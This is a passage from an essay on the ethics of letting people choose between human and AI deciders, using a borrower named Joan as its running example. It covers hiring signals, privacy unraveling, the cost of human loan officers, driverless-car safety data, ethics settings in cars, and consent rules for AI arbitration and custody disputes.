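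Information may also fail to protect people from a system that appeals to their feelings. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue this about social robots, which smile, hold people's gaze and prompt the reactions people have to living things. They cite experiments in which robots got people to pour orange juice on a plant or take a wrong turn during an evacuation. Someone may know that a robot has no feelings and still be unable to resist its influence. Berzuk and colleagues think physical robots affect people more strongly than characters on a screen do, but a friendly voice that recommends the first box could still sway Joan after telling her it is software. The bank would protect her better by keeping such recommendations off the form than by adding another warning.

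A good notice also doesn't excuse a bad system. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that hospitals owe patients accurate and reliable tools whether or not they disclose using them. If the bank knows that its model is broken, it should withdraw the first box, even if it could describe the fault clearly. Joan can accept an unknown risk only for herself. If her agent could also lose other people's money, those people would have to agree to that risk themselves.

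## What one person's choice does to others

A person's choice can affect other people even when it doesn't put their money at risk. For example, if strong job applicants tend to ask for a human interviewer, an employer may start to think less of applicants who don't. Economists call these side effects external effects.

### What an employer can infer

*Choice as Signal* (2026), by Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, models what happens when applicants choose their interviewer, using data from the Philippine interview study that Jabarian co-wrote. Chicago Booth summarises the paper in *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*. Applicants pick whichever interviewer they expect to make them look better, so an employer can learn something about them from their choice. The table compares the paper's three cases with a process in which applicants have no choice.

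| | Firm | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| The firm ignores the choice | Loses | Gain overall |
| The firm uses the choice and applicants don't know | Gains | Strong applicants gain, weak ones lose |
| The firm uses the choice and applicants know | Gains slightly | Strong applicants gain slightly, weak ones lose |

If the firm ignores which interviewer applicants chose, they can avoid the one who would notice their weaknesses. The firm then hires more people, including more who don't suit the job. If the firm takes the choice into account, it hires better, but weak applicants do worse than they would with no choice. Telling applicants how the firm will use their choice doesn't fix this.

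An invented example shows how much a choice can reveal. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants are strong, and 60% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones choose a human:

| | Choose a human | Choose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 300 | 200 |
| Weak applicants | 100 | 400 |
| Share who are strong | 75% | 33% |

Suppose either interviewer would pass 80% of strong applicants and 40% of weak ones. If the firm ignores which interviewer each applicant chose, it will think anyone who passes has a 67% chance of being strong. If it takes the choice into account, its estimate rises to 86% for those who passed with the human and falls to 50% for those who passed with the AI. An applicant who failed with the human also has a 50% chance of being strong, so the firm will rate passing with the AI no higher than failing with the human. The 200 strong applicants who chose the AI, perhaps because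 it could interview them that evening, are rated lower because 400 weak applicants also chose it.

Real choices may reveal much less. In the Philippines, the applicants who chose the AI had only slightly lower test scores. In *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, people who declined an AI interview had similar job outcomes to those who completed one. But people change their behaviour when they think someone is judging their use of AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to categorise images using AI recommendations, and offered them the prospect of a longer contract. The workers followed the recommendations less often, and did the job worse, when their evaluator could see how much they relied on AI.

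In Jabarian and Reshidi's simulations, combining human and AI screening produced the best overall results. According to HCL Review's *AI Adoption as Screening Design*, a secondary account of their paper, preliminary estimates suggest that giving everyone both interviews would raise job offers by about 7% and cut involuntary departures by about 24%. But applicants who object to talking to an AI would no longer have a choice. Chicago Booth suggests that policymakers who want to protect weaker applicants may need to limit how firms use personal data or require firms to assign interviewers arbitrarily.

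Joan's bank promised never to use her choice of decider to judge her or set her rate. That puts the bank in the first row of the table, where the institution loses. So the bank may be tempted to break the promise, and Joan would have trouble finding out if it did.

### When declining counts against people

If the strong applicants who chose the AI learn how the firm reads their choice, they will switch to the human. The remaining AI group will then look even worse, which gives others a reason to switch. The legal scholar Scott Peppet describes a similar process in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). He begins with an old example from economics in which a buyer can't open a crate of oranges before paying for it. The crate holds at most 100, and sellers may stay silent but not lie. A seller with 100 will say so, because otherwise the buyer will assume there are fewer. The buyer then knows that a silent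 seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 says so too, and so on down to the seller with one orange.

Peppet argues that personal information can unravel in the same way. Good drivers let an insurer monitor their cars in return for a discount, and the insurer comes to assume that anyone who refuses is a bad driver. An executive whose company was testing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León expected everyone to join eventually, because "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

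Suppose Joan's bank offers a lower rate to people who let its model read three years of their accounts. Applicants who want a loan officer to decide fill in a short form instead, and the bank charges them all the same rate, based on their average risk. Borrowers fall into five groups of equal size, with default risks of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and they know which group they are in.

| Groups who still choose the officer | Average risk | Who leaves next |
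|---|---|---|
| 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% | 6% | The 2% and 4% groups |
| 6%, 8%, 10% | 8% | The 6% group |
| 8%, 10% | 9% | The 8% group |
| 10% | 10% | Nobody |

If Joan's risk is 4% but she wants a person to hear about her maintenance contract, she has to pay the rate for a 10% risk. She is free to refuse the model, but each of the other safe borrowers who accepted it for a discount made refusing more expensive.

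Unraveling often stops before everyone has disclosed. Cooper (2023), in *Does Privacy Want to Unravel?*, notes little evidence of it in what firms disclose about their own data practices. Peppet describes a study of salad dressings from before American law required nutrition labels. The makers of low-fat dressings consistently used labels and the makers of fattier ones didn't, perhaps because shoppers couldn't tell how much fat a missing label implied. He thinks this offers little comfort when an insurance company is drawing the conclusions, since it knows exactly what a failure to disclose may mean, and the same is true of a bank.

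Social norms can also slow the process. When American colleges made it optional to report scores on the SAT, an admissions test, Black and female applicants were more likely than others to withhold reasonably good scores. The researchers thought many of them might see the test as unfair. If enough good applicants withhold their scores on principle, colleges can conclude less from a missing score. The same would be true of Joan's third box. If a fifth of the borrowers in every group insisted on an officer whatever the price, the average risk among the officers' customers would be about 7.8% instead of 10%. So the political objectors Ploug and Holm want to protect would also help people who choose an officer for other reasons.

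Peppet considers three kinds of rule against unraveling. A rule against asking for information usually fails, because people with something good to report will volunteer it. He mentions a student who was frustrated to learn that another woman was telling employers she didn't want children in the next five years, which pressured every other female candidate to say something similar. A rule against volunteering information would severely restrict speech. That leaves rules against using the information, such as the American rule that jurors may not hold a defendant's silence against him.

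A ban on using Joan's choice would suit the bank best, but it has two weaknesses. First, the bank might find a substitute for the forbidden fact. Peppet gives the example of colleges that promise not to consider whether applicants need financial aid but can still favour people who apply early, who tend to need less of it. Second, safe borrowers lose their discount when the bank has to treat everyone alike. That loss is considerable if people are hiding three years of accounts, but probably small if they have only said whether they would rather deal with a person. The law could therefore let the bank reward people for sharing their accounts but forbid it to penalise them for asking for an officer, as long as the officer may read the accounts too.

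### Who can still get a person

People who choose the machine can also make the human option more expensive, without revealing anything about themselves. Jabarian says AI interviewers are attractive because they are "always available", according to Chicago Booth. Similar convenience could draw many customers away from the bank's officers.

At the salary assumed earlier, an officer who serves 900 applicants a year costs $100 per applicant. If the bank charges this to the people who use the officer, and a third of them switch to the model, the remaining 600 must pay $150 each. If another third leave at that price, the charge rises to $225. After five such rounds in total, about 119 people are left, paying roughly $760 each. These are the people who can afford the charge, and they may not be the ones who most need an officer.

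In an interview with Berruezo (2026), *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, Dean Ball says that dealing with another human may become a luxury, and that having more humans around could be a status symbol because they're so expensive. He thinks people's preferences will keep mattering only if political and economic power stays widely distributed.

The people left with the machine might not be worse off. If the model makes fewer mistakes than the officers, poorer applicants would get more accurate decisions for free, while richer applicants paid for less accurate decisions. But a model that is more accurate on average can still misjudge a poor self-employed applicant, who would have no alternative. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out another danger in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When the parents who care most about quality move their children to private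 schools, the public schools lose the people most likely to complain and get things fixed. Similarly, if lawyers and managers never deal with the bank's model, it may take much longer for anyone to notice that it misjudges seasonal income.

Human attention could also become a sign of status. When everyone uses the software, nobody is insulted by it. But if the bank's best customers get to meet an officer, Joan can infer from the model's refusal that the bank values her less, even if the refusal is polite and correct.

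The bank can prevent most of this by spreading the cost over all applicants, which came to $9 each at its size. But even if seeing an officer is free, a nine-day wait puts people who need a quick answer at a disadvantage. If there aren't enough officers, the bank could reserve some appointments for people its model tends to misjudge, or assign appointments by lottery. Both seem fairer than charging, at least for decisions as important as credit or housing.

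### Joan at the wheel

The most serious external effects are physical. If Joan gets her second van and drives it herself, she could injure a cyclist who had no say in who or what was driving. Driverless cars give the best current evidence of how much difference this makes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has compared its crashes over 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, with an estimate for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas:

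| Crashes that involved | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 |

The 82% reduction in the first row includes an adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that human drivers are thought not to report to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

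These are the company's own figures, but independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, the overall crash rate was slightly higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars were 91% less likely to rear-end another vehicle and 40% less likely to be rear-ended.

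The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the study. It didn't cover freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. Driverless cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk in a collision. Empty trips don't affect the figures for pedestrians and cyclists, who matter most here because they didn't choose the ride.

Anticipating results like these, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that it is unethical to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers, and that human driving should be illegal once the cars are safer for third parties. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't consented. The public already accepts this about drunk driving, and compared with a safer machine, they say, sober human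 drivers are "the moral equivalent of drunk robots". Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, make a similar argument and add that the usual reasons for compulsory vaccination also support compulsory driverless cars.

The comparison with drink-driving is surprisingly apt. Researchers usually estimate that a driver at the American alcohol limit is about three or four times as likely to crash as a sober one. According to Waymo's figures, average human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars.

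But the law doesn't forbid every avoidable risk. Sparrow and Howard admit that governments could save lives by lowering speed limits but choose not to. If Joan is an average driver and drives 10,000 miles a year on the kind of streets Waymo covers, she'll have about one more crash that injures a pedestrian every 315 years than a Waymo would. That sounds like a risk a free society could tolerate, but if a million people make the same choice, there will be about 3,200 more such crashes each year.

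Joan may also be a better driver than average. A small minority of young or reckless drivers cause most fatal crashes, so a machine can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. Sparrow and Howard expected engineers to close this gap quickly. To match Waymo's injury rate, Joan would now have to be more than five times as safe as the average driver. Some people surely are that safe on a good day, but the police can't tell who they are.

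Sparrow and Howard think it plausible that the law will require new cars to drive themselves, with no manual option, or will forbid people to drive manually if their car can drive itself. They don't expect governments to take away cars that people already own. They also expect lower prices to encourage people to switch, because driverless cars should be cheaper to insure and rent. Driving could then become an expensive hobby, much as talking to a loan officer could become a luxury. The higher price is easier to defend for driving, because a human driver's insurance premium reflects the danger to other people, while a loan officer's fee mostly reflects how many other customers have stopped using one.

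For now, the case for a ban is good only on city streets where people can get an affordable driverless ride. Joan has to carry tools and boiler parts, so a taxi wouldn't work for her. A city could start by requiring new cars that can drive themselves to do so, and let Joan keep driving her van until she can buy one that drives itself.

### Whose life the car protects

Even if everyone rode in driverless cars, people could still choose how the cars behave. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) proposed an "ethical knob" in a paper of that name. Before a journey, a passenger could choose whether, in an unavoidable deadly crash, the car would favour other people's lives, treat all lives equally or favour her own. The passenger would make the moral decision, and the manufacturer would only carry it out. The columnist Bartlett would like something similar, "a little lever" to adjust according to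 mood.

Gogoll and Müller (2017) argue in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* that personal ethics settings would leave nearly everyone worse off. Suppose each person in a city has a 10-in-a-million chance of dying on the road each year when all cars treat lives equally. Anyone who switches to a selfish setting cuts her own risk by 2 in a million but adds a total of 5 in a million to other people's risk, spread across the city. If everyone switches, each person's risk is 10 − 2 + 5, or 13 in a million. Even people who would accept the equal setting may choose the selfish one to avoid being the only ones without it, so they all do better if the law requires the equal setting.

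People may refuse to use cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed nearly 2,000 Americans. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers, and said they would be less willing to buy a driverless car if the government required it to make such sacrifices. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that a mandatory setting could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

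Waymo's record suggests that this warning matters more than the setting. Its cars had 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if all 3 had involved a choice between lives, which is very unlikely, the setting could have affected only those 3, while putting people off the cars would have brought back the other 55. So legislators should first try to get people into the safer cars, then forbid selfish settings if they can do so without scaring passengers away. They could still let an adult who travels alone choose to protect others at greater risk to herself, but an adult with a child in the car shouldn't be able to make that choice for the child.

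### When two people want different deciders

Joan's choice between an officer and a model affects other applicants only indirectly. In a lawsuit, one decision applies to both parties, and they may disagree about whether a person or a model should make it.

Suppose a landlord refuses to pay Joan $4,000 for a new boiler. She wants an AI arbitrator that can decide tomorrow, and he wants a judge who can hear the case in eight months. The obvious rule is to use the AI only if both consent, and otherwise send the case to the judge. Either of them can then veto the AI. If the AI were the default instead, and both had to consent to a judge, either could veto the judge. So a consent rule isn't neutral between the two deciders, because whoever prefers the default gets it whenever the two disagree about who should decide.

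American federal courts already apply this rule in two forms to human deciders. A magistrate judge, who has less independence than a full federal judge, can try a civil case only if all the parties consent. In many civil cases, either side can insist on a jury even if the other prefers to have a judge decide alone. These rules favour the decider with the stronger claim to legitimacy, which for now would be a human judge rather than a machine.

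A veto can also be valuable to someone who doesn't care who decides. Suppose Joan has a 70% chance of winning before either decider, so her claim is worth $2,800 on average. The AI arbitrator would cost her $50 and a court case would cost her $900 in fees and lost work, so she can expect to net $2,750 from arbitration but only $1,900 from court. If the landlord can insist on a judge, he can offer her $2,000 to settle, and she has good reason to take it. If she does, the case ends without a human decision, and his right to one has saved him at least $750.

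The two of them could avoid this by agreeing on an arbitrator before she installs the boiler, when neither expects a dispute. That works between equals, but a company that writes the same contract for a million customers knows that most disputes will be complaints against it. It can test ten AI arbitrators and pick the one that awards customers the least. The law should probably not hold customers to a clause naming the arbitrator unless they accept that arbitrator again after the dispute begins.

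For small claims about money, a better rule would have a machine decide first and let either side reject the result and go to a judge. Anyone who rejected the result and did no better before the judge would pay the other side's costs, unless they were too poor to take that risk. A landlord, for example, could still go to a judge, but he would have to pay for the delay if he did no better there. Some American courts have long used a similar rule for human arbitration.

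Custody is different because the decision is also about the children. Suppose a father wants an AI system to decide where two children will live, because he thinks judges favour mothers. The mother wants a judge, because she doubts that a system trained on past cases would understand their younger daughter's fear of changing schools. Either might be right. But even if both parents wanted the AI system, their consent wouldn't cover the children, and courts already review parents' agreements to protect children's interests. People also disagree about what is best for a child, so the objection that Cox and others raise about unsettled goals applies here more than almost anywhere else.

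The law should therefore have a judge decide where the children live, whatever the parents prefer. But software could work out child support in seconds, because American states already calculate it with formulas based mainly on the parents' incomes. Either parent could still ask the judge to depart from that amount, as they can now.
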